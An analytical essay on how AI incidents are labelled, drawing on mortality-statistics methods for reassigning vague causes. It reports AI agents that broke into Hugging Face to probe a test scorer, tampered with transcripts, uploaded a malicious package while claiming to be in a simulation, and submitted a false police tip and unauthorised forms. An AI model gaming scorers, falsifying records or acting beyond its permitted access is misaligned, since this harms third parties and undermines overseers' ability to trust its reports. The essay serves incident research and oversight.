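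Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. They had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. It called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said the models were so "hyperfocused" on the test that they broke into Hugging Face for the solutions. The account no longer involved a human attacker, but OpenAI still presented the incident mainly as a security matter.

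OpenAI then let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts and a message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

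Many of these agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they had to exploit did not allow a break-in. They soon found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

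OpenAI published its own revised account on the same day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot" and identifies four patterns of misalignment behind it:

- reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend
- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible
- unauthorised communication
- agents adopting goals from one another

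Deception isn't on the list, though there is some evidence for adding it. The Decoder reported that METR had already proposed that investigators of such incidents ask whether an agent took active steps to deceive people. METR's agreement with OpenAI also included a question about concealment. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of which were small tests as far as METR could see.

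In every case METR saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scorer, not people. Trying to fool the scorer is at least attempted deception, because an automated system can be the target, but it is poor evidence that the agents were scheming against OpenAI's staff. METR had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that it describes as often unreliable, and more skilful tampering would have been harder to spot. OpenAI also limited the dates the investigation covered, and the investigators did not examine the message boards that agents had used in May or the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July.

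The first labels were partly right. Hugging Face correctly said that AI agents had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, but its guess about a jailbroken or downloadable model was wrong. OpenAI's "cyber incident" was correct but, like "sepsis" for the cyclist, left out what had led to it. The two companies later learned more, but the cause was still not fully settled. In its August account, OpenAI still names looking up solutions as a primary driver, while METR puts more weight on the scorer.

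### How Anthropic changed its label

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that surrounds a model and lets it act.

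Other records repeated that explanation. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor dated 1 September, attributes the break-ins to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, describes a further search for sandbox escapes, in which a model exploits a flaw to leave its sealed test environment, and for misconfigured sandboxes. A model that gets out through access left open, and dismisses evidence that the systems it reaches are real, does not fit neatly into either category.

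On 9 September Anthropic revised its assessment and identified two forms of misalignment, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, and fifteen real systems installed it. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic had largely taken these statements at face value.

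Staff tested that belief by re-running the model from various points in the transcript with different evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

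Much of the July account still held, however. The connection was a mistake, and Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened without it. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It reclassified the incidents from an operational failure to misalignment, but its July account was still closer to the September finding than an assumption that the models were scheming would have been.

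The September assessment also added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and staff noticed them only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic had a complete record of the incident, but for seven months no list of incidents included it. After the discovery, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else of similar severity.

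### The false police tip

Anthropic published a further report on 9 October about unintended actions by its models. In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case.

The first label for this event was "spam". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the message marked that way in the website's tip records, and that nobody had forwarded it to them. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The label was suitable for sorting tips, but a researcher looking for AI misconduct would never have found the case under it.

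The police were the first to describe the message publicly, calling it a "false homicide tip", according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic's report later described most of the behaviours it covered as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. In another case in the report, a model should have stopped before submitting forms to a government website, but it submitted them.

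The police were right that the tip was false, but that doesn't explain why the model sent it. The label "persistence" fits the government forms better than the tip. Haiku was assigned to invent tasks and perform them, so it may have sent the tip because it thought that was the assignment. That would make the tip an ordinary error in a badly designed exercise. This reading seems better than calling the tip attempted deception. The message was untrue and served the task, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model was trying to mislead detectives for some purpose of its own.

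Some labels don't identify a cause. According to Fortune, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, a description that could cover a bug, a lie or an attempted escape.

Outside observers sometimes choose a label that is too strong. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, reviewed three sets of incidents from that summer: the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's first three cases, and a UK AI Security Institute test in which a Claude agent used fake identities. The opening of IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) lists deception, manipulation and scheming among the behaviours. But in its case-by-case analysis, IST attributes deception and manipulation only to the UK test, and scheming to none of the three. It also says that the agents seemed focused on completing their tasks rather than on any broader goal. A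 coder who read only the opening could easily add three cases of scheming to a database.

### What companies must report by law

Regulators' definitions determine whether a company has to report a case. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its consequences, which Sidhu and colleagues list as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A company has 2 days to report an infrastructure disruption, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident. Like the OECD's definition, the Act's leaves out deception that causes no harm.

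The Act has a separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission has published a template for those reports. The EU's code of practice for such models calls for an account of the chain of events and a root cause analysis, where an investigator could record deception. But a report is required only after a serious incident, so the template can add detail only about deception that caused harm.

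California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, comes closer to defining incidents by the model's behaviour. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It doesn't require harm, but the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

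New York has adopted the same definition in its RAISE Act. An earlier version tied safety incidents to critical harm, defined as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured or at least a billion dollars in damage.

The table applies the definitions to five invented cases and adds METR's catalogue for comparison.

| Deceptive act | EU serious incident | California and New York | METR's catalogue |
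|---|---|---|---|
| An agent invents test results for a customer, with no serious harm | Missed | Missed, because the target is the customer | Eligible |
| A model lies to its overseers in a test designed to provoke lying | Missed | Missed | Excluded |
| A model hides a trivial shortcut from its developer's monitoring | Missed | Missed, because the risk is too small | Eligible |
| A model evades that monitoring to prepare a dangerous action, and staff stop it in time | Missed | Covered if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Eligible |
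| An agent's false safety report leads to a death | Covered | Covered if it counts as loss of control | Eligible if it acted against its user's intention |

It makes sense to exclude deception that a test was designed to produce, because developers run such tests to find weaknesses and might run fewer if they had to report each deception they elicited to the state. The exclusion is harder to apply when a test was designed for something else. ExploitGym measured hacking, so the exclusion arguably does not cover agents that tampered with their transcripts during the test.

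It is still unclear whether the break-in met the rest of California's fourth definition. The agents researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and OpenAI took the incident as a warning that loss of control was possible. But the agents' deception was aimed at a scorer, and the alterations METR found were only tests. A lawyer could argue that a benchmark's scorer is not part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". The question may never come up if OpenAI calls the conduct reward hacking.

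Reports can also fall due before a developer has settled on the right label. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Anthropic published its first label 6 days after identifying the three July incidents, and changed it 41 days later. If the law had required a report on them, the state would probably have received the label that Anthropic later regretted, and would have needed an amended report to correct it.

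The public may never see the labels in these reports, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public-records law. From January 2027, SB 53 also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The summary could show how many incidents the office had reviewed, but outsiders could not use it to compare a company's first description of a particular case with what investigators found later.

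### Reasons to choose a mild label, and reasons to disclose

A company has practical reasons to call an incident an "operational failure" rather than "deception". Staff can fix an operational failure such as an open internet connection in an afternoon, whereas a finding of misalignment may delay a model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while it checked its models' behaviour and its safeguards. Disclosure also attracts official scrutiny, which other companies will have noticed. IST reports that a congressional subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing and that a group of state attorneys general instructed it to preserve records.

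But it isn't always obvious which label is milder. A company that blames the test setup is blaming its own staff, while one that blames the model can say it was surprised by how capable the model was. OpenAI said in its July announcement that the break-in involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", an embarrassing admission that also works as advertising. A finding of misalignment can also support a policy position. In its September assessment, Anthropic cited the difficulty of testing alignment to argue for pacing AI development. None of this shows that either company chose its words for those reasons, and both published a good deal that made them look bad.

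Laboratories are under the most pressure to disclose an incident when someone else might do it first. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so staying silent would have been risky. Anthropic was under less pressure, because neither of the two affected organisations it could initially reach had noticed anything. It published anyway, and urged other laboratories to search their records. It has since promised to regularly publish findings about model behaviour beyond those in system cards, with criteria for what it will report and when. Such criteria would make it harder to leave out an awkward case if Anthropic sets them before it knows which cases they will cover.

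Outside investigators also have incentives. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR also needs companies to keep inviting it to investigate. It acknowledges in a footnote that its staff worried about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry affected judgement calls in the drafting, editing and redaction. METR still stands by its substantive conclusions.

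## Reassigning cases filed under vague causes

Many entries on death certificates are as vague as OpenAI's "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. A doctor who writes "heart failure" has recorded how someone died but not what caused the heart failure. If statisticians dropped these deaths, every other cause would look rarer than it is, so they reassign the deaths to likelier causes using a stated rule or model. This is called redistribution. Some rules work much better than others, and the simplest would do little to reveal deception in AI records.

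### Garbage codes and their four classes

Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez introduced the term "garbage coding" in 1996, according to *Algorithms for enhancing public health utility of national causes-of-death data*. The term comes from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which estimates how many people worldwide die or fall ill from each cause. Some researchers find it insulting to the doctors concerned and prefer to call these deaths "ill-defined".

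To find garbage codes, GBD staff try to place every ICD code on a tree of causes. The tree has three broad groups: injuries, non-communicable diseases, and a group that combines infections with maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions. Each group divides into narrower causes. For example, non-communicable diseases include cardiovascular diseases, which include stroke, which is divided into types. Garbage codes have no place on the tree because they cannot or should not be an underlying cause. Johnson and colleagues' examples include senility, which cannot be a cause of death; back pain, which is a symptom; heart failure, which results from some other disease; and cancer of an ill-defined site, which is too vague.

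The study then grades each garbage code by how much it leaves open.

| Class | What the code leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which of the three broad groups the cause belongs to | Sepsis |
| 2 | The cause within one broad group | Unspecified unintentional injury |
| 3 | The cause within a narrower group, such as cancers | Cancer of an ill-defined site |
| 4 | The type of a single disease | Unspecified stroke |

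Classes 1 and 2 matter most for policy, because they can mislead a government about which kinds of disease are killing people. In 2015, or the nearest year with data, they made up 3.7% to 67.3% of registered deaths, depending on the location. The range for classes 3 and 4 was 2.4% to 34.6%. The shares also vary widely within countries. In Brazil, classes 1 and 2 accounted for 8.5% of deaths in the state of Espírito Santo and 29.5% in Bahia, although both states use the same classification.

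Vague codes are also more common for some groups, such as old people. *Estimating cause-specific mortality in Madagascar* (Masquelier, Pison and colleagues, 2019) examined 40 years of death registers from the capital, Antananarivo. Classes 1 and 2 made up 14% of deaths among children under five and 51% among people aged 70 or over. Old people often have several illnesses, which makes it harder to tell which one began the decline.

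The share of deaths counted as having garbage codes depends partly on who draws up the list of those codes. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* (von der Lippe, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2020) reports that Australia's national study identified about 10% of the country's deaths in 2010 for redistribution, compared with 18% under the GBD's rules. Much of the difference came from codes that the Australians accepted as real causes.

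### Proportional reassignment in Germany

The simplest method assumes that the vague deaths had the same mix of causes as the well-described ones. The number of vague deaths that go to a cause is

A = G × K_c / K

where G is the number of deaths under the garbage code, K_c is the number of well-described deaths from cause c, and K is the number of well-described deaths from all the causes on the code's target list. The target list is the set of causes that experts think the code could stand for.

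German statisticians had few alternatives to this method, because the national data contain only one cause per death. Wengler, Gruhl and colleagues (2021), in *Redistributing ill-defined causes of death*, applied it to the 932,269 deaths that Germany registered in 2017, of which 26% were ill-defined. They grouped the garbage codes into packages, each with a target list from the GBD, and redistributed the packages one at a time, separately for each sex, age group and federal state. Among women aged 80 to 84, for example, 60.1% of the well-described strokes were ischaemic (caused by a blocked vessel), so they counted 60.1% of the unspecified strokes as ischaemic and divided the rest between two kinds of bleeding.

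Reassignment raised the national count of stroke deaths from 30,975 to 65,218 and roughly tripled the count for diabetes. But about 24,500 of the additional stroke deaths came from the "unspecified stroke" package, so doctors had already called them strokes and had only left out the type. The roughly 4,400 deaths reassigned from heart failure are a more substantial but less certain correction.

To give each result an uncertainty interval, Wengler and colleagues drew a cause at random 1,000 times for every ill-defined death, using the observed proportions as probabilities, and recorded how much the totals varied. Because the proportions stayed the same in every draw, the interval covers random variation in the draws but not error in the proportions. They acknowledge that they had no other data on causes to check the proportions against.

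The proportions are right only if doctors are equally likely to use the vague code whatever the true cause. Johnson and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but the GBD still relies on it for 39.6% of its garbage-coded deaths.

### Clues on the rest of the certificate

Statisticians can do better when they have the whole certificate. The certificate for a death filed under "sepsis" may list little else, but many other certificates mention sepsis and also name a proper underlying cause. The GBD uses these to work out which underlying causes usually lead to sepsis. This method, called multiple-cause analysis, covers 32.2% of the GBD's garbage-coded deaths.

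The calculation has three steps. A statistical model estimates, for each underlying cause, the fraction of deaths that involve sepsis, allowing for age, sex and the quality of local health care. The study multiplies each fraction by its own estimate of the total deaths from that cause, then converts the results into shares:

share of sepsis deaths sent to cause c = (f_c × D_c) / (sum of f × D over all causes)

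Here f_c is the fraction of deaths from cause c that involve sepsis, and D_c is the total number of deaths from that cause. In an invented example, sepsis is involved in 200 of 1,000 pneumonia deaths (20%) and 100 of 2,000 diabetes deaths (5%), so this method reassigns two-thirds of the deaths filed under "sepsis" to pneumonia. Proportional reassignment would have sent two-thirds to diabetes, because diabetes caused twice as many deaths in total.

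The method is partly circular because D_c comes from earlier GBD estimates, which already include redistributed deaths. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that if earlier estimates assigned too many deaths to a cause, later ones will too.

A variant deals with injuries of unknown origin. The death certificate may describe the wounds but not whether the person fell or was hit by a car. The GBD finds other deaths with the same combination of wounds and a known external cause, then divides the unexplained deaths among those causes in the same proportions.

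### When the certificate has no clues

Doctors don't write both "unspecified stroke" and "ischaemic stroke" on one certificate, so the other entries don't show which type of stroke it was. For codes like this, the GBD uses negative correlation, a method it applies to 27.8% of its garbage-coded deaths. The idea is that as doctors in a place get better at naming the type of stroke, they record fewer deaths as unspecified stroke and more as a specific type.

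The study first predicts each type's share of the well-described strokes from factors known to affect stroke deaths. It then checks whether the prediction errors are related to how common unspecified strokes are. If places with many unspecified strokes report less bleeding in the brain than the model predicts, the study infers that doctors there are leaving out cases of bleeding. It then raises the share to what the trend implies for a place where only 1% of strokes are unspecified. Finally, it scales the shares so that they add up to 100%. This method assumes that places differ mainly in how doctors fill in certificates, and the correction will be wrong if they also differ in disease in ways the model does not account for.

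The last method, for impairments such as anaemia, is rarely needed (0.4%). Anaemia can result from malaria or kidney disease, for example. The GBD already estimates how much of the disability from anaemia in living people is due to each cause, and it divides anaemia deaths in the same proportions, leaving out causes that never kill.

### Two answers for heart failure

The choice of method can greatly change the result. Ahern and colleagues, who introduced the negative-correlation approach in 2011, concluded that in developed countries all heart-failure deaths of men aged 50 or over should be reassigned to ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries starve the heart of blood. Foreman, Naghavi and Ezzati (2016), in *Improving the usefulness of US mortality data*, assigned only 25% of heart-failure deaths to that cause for American men aged 70 to 74. They assigned another 48% to other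 cardiovascular diseases and 15% to chronic respiratory diseases. The two groups of men are not identical, but this seems unlikely to explain much of the gap.

Foreman and colleagues trained a model on individual death certificates that listed heart failure as a contributing cause and gave a valid underlying cause. They then applied it to certificates that gave heart failure itself as the underlying cause. The other conditions on the certificate were the strongest predictors, and the model also used the year, the state, the person's race and the place of death. When a certificate mentioned both ischaemic heart disease and another cardiovascular disease, the other disease was more often the official underlying cause. The model therefore assigned fewer deaths to ischaemic heart disease than proportional reassignment, which would have given most of them to that category because it was larger.

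That result may reflect coding habits as much as heart disease. If certifiers and coders tend to choose high blood pressure over narrowed arteries when both are present, the model learns that habit. Foreman and colleagues also point out that their method fails if the main problem is misdiagnosis. It can find a cause the doctor wrote in the wrong place, but not one the doctor never recognised.

The results also depend on which causes a method allows as targets. Foreman and colleagues excluded cancers from the possible causes behind heart failure, so their model could not reassign any heart-failure deaths to cancer. The German study included cancers and reassigned about 6,000 of its 39,300 heart-failure deaths to them.

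Nobody can say for certain which answer is right. The ideal test would take deaths with a cause known from an autopsy and see where each method puts them, but doctors seldom give a garbage code to a death investigated so thoroughly. Audits of maternal deaths in several countries offer a partial check. They are in line with the 40% average increase in maternal deaths that redistribution produced in the database behind *Algorithms for enhancing public health utility of national causes-of-death data*. Other checks are weaker. After redistribution, the Antananarivo registers agreed very closely with the GBD's estimates for Madagascar in 1990, but, as Masquelier and colleagues acknowledge, the GBD had used the same registers to make those estimates. They also found that agreement was considerably worse by 2015.

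### Overdoses with no drug named

American overdose statistics have a problem closer to that of AI incidents, because people know roughly what happened but the record omits the detail that matters. On about a quarter of the death certificates for fatal drug poisonings in 2012, the certifier named no specific drug, so any count of deaths from a particular drug was too low.

In some US counties, certifiers nearly always named a drug on the death certificate after a drug poisoning, and in others they often didn't. *Drug poisoning deaths in the United States, 1999–2012* (Ruhm, 2016) used this difference to model the chance that a certificate mentioned a given drug, based on the county's rate of naming drugs and the person's age, sex, race, education and region. Ruhm then used the model to predict what the certificates would have shown if every county had always named at least one drug. This raised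 the count of deaths involving opioid painkillers in 2012 from 16,007 to 22,534.

Proportional reassignment would have worked fairly well here. Certifiers named a drug in 75.8% of cases, and dividing 16,007 by 0.758 gives about 21,100 deaths, which closes most of the gap between 16,007 and Ruhm's figure. Opioid painkillers already appeared on more than half of the certificates that named any drug, so even a crude method could detect them.

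Ruhm's model could correct the national count but not any one certificate. It reduced the predicted share of certificates with no named drug from 24.2% to 3.7%, where zero would have been perfect, but it had limited ability to predict which drugs had killed a particular person. Redistributed AI incidents would have the same limit, so nobody could use them to accuse a particular model of lying.

Boslett and colleagues (2020) compared several ways of predicting whether opioids were involved in 138,015 unclassified overdoses. According to the abstract in Physician's Weekly, adding the other causes on the death certificate made the predictions substantially more accurate, but adding facts about the county did not. Scientific American reported that the correction more than doubled the number of apparent opioid deaths in Alabama, Indiana, Louisiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania. Ruhm had found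 that certifiers in all five states were among the least likely to name a drug.

An easier remedy is to read the text of the death certificate. The ICD puts fentanyl and the much weaker painkiller tramadol under the same code, so the codes can't separate them. Garnett, Cisewski and Ahmad (2026), in *Drugs Most Frequently Involved in Drug Overdose Deaths*, searched certificates for drug names, including street names and misspellings. Their program also checks the context, so that "not drug related" doesn't count as a drug. When a new drug appears, the researchers add it to the list and search the earlier years again. In 2021 xylazine, an animal sedative, first ranked among the 15 drugs most often involved in overdose deaths, and by 2023 it was fourth.

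Text search finds only what somebody wrote down, so Garnett and colleagues treat their counts as minimums. They also warn that some of the apparent growth in deaths involving particular drugs could come from more complete certificates, since the share of overdose certificates that named a drug or class of drugs rose from 87.7% in 2017 to 96.0% in 2023. If AI companies start publishing fuller incident reports, recorded cases of deception could rise in the same way even if models behave no differently.

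### Grading the vague labels in AI records

AI incidents have no agreed list of garbage codes, but the GBD's grading is easy to adapt. Suppose that the tree of causes starts with two groups. One contains things people do, such as misuse and attacks. The other contains faults and behaviour of the system, including broken software, ordinary errors, deception and scheming. Some common labels would then fall into these classes:

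| Label | What it leaves open | Suggested class |
|---|---|---|
| "Other", "unexpected behaviour" | Whether the cause was a person or the system | 1 |
| "Security breach" | Whether an outsider, an employee or an AI agent got in | 1 |
| "Malfunction", "lack of capability or robustness" | Whether software around the model broke, the model made an error, or it deceived someone | 2 |
| "Hallucination" (a false statement that a model presents as fact) | Whether the falsehood was an error or served a goal | 3 |
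| "Deception", with no purpose given | Whether the model wanted to get its task accepted or had a covert goal | 4 |

These grades are debatable, and the labels aren't always vague. If someone asks a chatbot for a reading list and it invents a book, "hallucination" is probably specific enough. Mortality researchers disagree in the same way about sepsis, which some experts accept as the underlying cause of at least some deaths. Treating every "malfunction" as vague would cast doubt on thousands of records of ordinary bugs. A narrower rule could count the label as vague only when the incident involves a system capable of deceiving someone and the record also mentions a false statement or a missing log.

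So few incidents in the AI Incident Database have the MIT label "other" for intent or entity that redistributing them would change almost nothing. The classifier nearly always picks a definite category, and even a label as broad as "lack of capability or robustness" sounds like a finding. Most of the work would be deciding which of the 253 incidents under that label are really vague, before any method could reassign them.

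### Splitting 100 vague incidents

Suppose a database has 300 incidents. Investigators have established the cause of 200 of them: 180 errors, 18 attacks and 2 deceptions. The other 100 are labelled only "malfunction" or "unexpected behaviour". Proportional reassignment classifies 90 of these as errors, 9 as attacks and 1 as a deception, so the corrected database has 3 deceptions.

Now suppose that 20 of the 100 vague incidents were deceptions. The true total is then 22, but the method still gives 3, because it does not use the contents of the vague incidents. It assumes that deceptions are no more likely than errors to get a vague label. In this example they are far more likely to get one. The ratio of vague to known incidents is 10 for deceptions and about 0.4 for all other kinds, so it is about 25 times as high for deceptions.

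An analyst who suspects this can put it into the formula. If r is the number of times higher that ratio is for deceptions, then

deceptions among the vague incidents = 100 × 2r / (198 + 2r)

| r | Deceptions among the 100 | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | about 5 | about 7 |
| 10 | about 9 | about 11 |
| 25 | about 20 | about 22 |

We might expect r to be above 1, because a successful deception hides the evidence an investigator would need to identify it. But r could also be below 1, because journalists like stories about AI deception, and if they report every case as deception, the vague incidents may contain none. The formula can't be used to determine which is true, so someone would have to investigate a sample of the vague incidents.

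Without such a sample, an analyst can still test the extremes. *Smoking, education level and excess premature deaths in the USA* does this for overdoses. Its main analysis leaves deaths from unspecified drugs out of the opioid total, and a second analysis includes them all. The main results stayed the same, so the missing detail didn't matter for that question. In the invented database, the same test puts the number of deceptions anywhere from 2 to 102. That range is too wide to be much use, but it shows that the 3 shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

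Mislabeled cases among the known causes also distort the results. Suppose that 10 of the 180 "errors" were really deceptions that investigators missed. Redistribution only moves vague cases, so it leaves those 10 where they are, and it uses the inflated number of errors to decide where the vague cases go. With correct labels, the known cases would include 12 deceptions, and a proportional split would add 6 more, for a total of 18 instead of 3. Conversely, if the 2 known deceptions were really ordinary bugs with sensational headlines, redistribution would raise a false count of 2 to 3.

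The formula can't reassign vague incidents to a cause that has no known cases. If the database had no confirmed deceptions, the formula would return zero whatever value of r the analyst chose, because it would multiply r by zero. The more sophisticated methods have the same limit, because each needs a list of target causes and examples of the cause to learn from. A model trained only on errors and attacks will divide all the vague incidents between those two causes, however good its data. Even the GBD corrects misfiled HIV deaths in a separate step after redistribution.

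### Extra fields for AI incidents

The overdose studies suggest that adding more information to each record would help most. American mortality data have room for one underlying cause and up to 20 contributing ones, according to *Methodological Complexities in Quantifying Rates of Fatal Opioid-Related Overdose*. A few extra fields in an AI incident record could serve the same purpose as the contributing causes, provided they hold facts someone can check without first deciding whether the model meant to deceive.

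The table shows how such fields might look for the Replit deletion and for the case in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

| Field | Replit deletion | Mythos 5 upload |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system make a false statement about its actions or situation? | Yes, to the user, about the rollback | Yes, in its own reasoning, about being in a simulation |
| Did it invent or alter records? | Yes, it produced fake data | Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence |
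| Did the falsehood help it finish its task? | Unclear | Possibly, since it kept going |
| Did a person steer it towards harm? | No | No, but the task was a hacking exercise |
| Did a fault in the set-up contribute? | Yes, it could reach the live database | Yes, an open internet connection |
| What is the evidence? | The user's posts and news reports | Full transcripts and repeated runs |

The two incidents look quite different in these fields, although a coder could reasonably call both malfunctions. Neither set of answers proves deception, but the Replit entries show where to look for it, because they combine a false statement to a person with invented data.

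Each field also needs a "not checked" option. A blank could mean that investigators looked for altered logs and found none, or that nobody looked, and a model trained on the data would treat both the same way. The evidence field matters because the model should give a system's own explanation of what it did much less weight than a complete log.

A program could fill in some of these fields for older incidents by searching their descriptions for phrases such as "fabricated", "claimed the tests had passed" or "deleted the logs". It would need rules about context, as the overdose program does, to leave out the human scammers. Editors could add phrases as new behaviours appear and rerun the search on the whole archive. But the search can't find a lie that the original news report left out.

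For serious cases, better evidence would be preferable to any of these methods. According to von der Lippe and colleagues, Australia's statisticians use direct evidence from linked cancer registries and coroners' findings where they can. They use multiple-cause data when no direct evidence exists, and proportional reassignment only when neither is suitable. The direct evidence for an AI incident is usually in the company's logs. If a database could link its entry on an incident to the developer's own investigation, its maintainers would not have to guess the cause.

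Collecting enough incidents to train a model on the new fields would take a long time. Boslett and colleagues had 494,316 overdoses with a known drug to train on. METR's catalogue has only 44 incidents, and its bias towards interesting cases would make a model greatly overestimate how common concealment is. The fields could be useful much sooner as counts. Garnett and colleagues count a death that involved both cocaine and heroin under both drugs, without deciding which one caused it. An AI database could likewise publish the number of incidents in which a system made a false statement about its own actions, whatever main label each incident had. That number would include honest errors, so it would be an upper limit on the recorded deceptions of that kind.

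## Detecting a new cause hidden among familiar ones

Redistribution starts from a code that looks wrong, so it misses deaths filed under a specific, plausible code that is incorrect. Suppose a 32-year-old woman dies of tuberculosis and her doctor writes "tuberculosis" on the certificate. If she developed tuberculosis because HIV had weakened her immune system, HIV is the underlying cause under ICD rules, and the code is wrong. The GBD uses a separate correction for HIV to deal with such deaths. A deception filed as an ordinary bug poses the same problem, because the label is plausible and usually right.

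### AIDS deaths under other names

South Africa had one of the world's largest HIV epidemics, but its death statistics understated it. In a national sample of death certificates, HIV accounted for 8.7% of deaths in 2001, while models of the epidemic predicted 30%, according to aidsmap's *HIV/AIDS deaths in South Africa are substantially underreported*. Epidemiologists concluded in 2001 that HIV probably caused about 40% of deaths between the ages of 15 and 49, according to GroundUp's *Mbeki is wrong about death statistics*. President Thabo Mbeki, who played down the epidemic, told the national broadcaster in 2004 that nobody knew what was killing South Africans.

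Certifiers left HIV off death certificates for several reasons. Most people had never been tested, and doctors without the full medical history recorded the illness they saw. Some patients feared stigma and asked their doctors to keep the diagnosis private. Many funeral and life insurance policies excluded deaths from HIV, so families might press for another cause. Birnbaum, Murray and Lozano (2011) point out in *Exposing misclassified HIV/AIDS deaths in South Africa* that community leaders in rural areas filled in a shortened certificate and often omitted HIV.

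In South Africa, the ages of the dead helped researchers identify HIV deaths that had been recorded under other causes. Most diseases kill few people in their thirties, but HIV kills mainly infants and sexually active adults. *Identifying deaths from AIDS in South Africa* (Groenewald, Nannan and colleagues, 2005) compared death rates in 1996, when the epidemic was fairly new, with those in 2000–2001. Among adults, deaths certified as HIV had risen most for women aged 30 to 34 and men aged 35 to 39, and had also risen steeply among small children. The researchers then checked 22 other causes for an increase with the same age pattern. They found it in nine, including tuberculosis, pneumonia, diarrhoea and meningitis, and treated the increase in those nine as hidden HIV deaths.

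The hidden deaths made up 61% of all HIV deaths. aidsmap reports that they accounted for 31,999 of 53,185 HIV deaths among men, 34,345 of 59,445 among women and 26,715 of 40,724 among children under five. Tuberculosis and lung infections accounted for about 80% of the hidden deaths in men and 70% in women. Together, the hidden and certified HIV deaths equalled 93% of the number a demographic model had predicted for 2000. The model was not a fully independent check, because Groenewald and colleagues had also taken the total number of deaths from it.

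Their method also relied on 1996 being a clean baseline, with few misfiled HIV deaths and with other causes holding steady afterwards. Birnbaum and colleagues replaced that baseline with the pattern in the rest of the world. For each cause and sex, they divided the death rate at each age by the average rate at ages 65 to 79, where they expected few HIV deaths. They did this once for South Africa and once for all other countries with usable data. The hidden HIV deaths at a given age are then

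hidden rate = observed rate − (global relative rate × South African rate at ages 65 to 79)

In an invented example, the global death rate from tuberculosis at ages 30 to 34 is 0.3 times the rate in old age. If South Africa's old-age rate is 200 per 100,000, its expected rate at 30 to 34 is 60. If the observed rate is 300, the method moves the excess 240 deaths per 100,000 to HIV.

Dividing by the old-age rate matters because South Africa might simply have more tuberculosis than other countries. Twice as much at every age would leave its relative rates the same, and they change only if the extra deaths are concentrated in some ages. Birnbaum and colleagues plotted the curves for 47 categories and looked for those in which South Africa's relative death rate was too high between ages 20 and 45. Fourteen qualified, including the garbage codes, which were grouped as one category. Ischaemic heart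 disease followed the global curve. Injuries varied too much between countries for the comparison to work.

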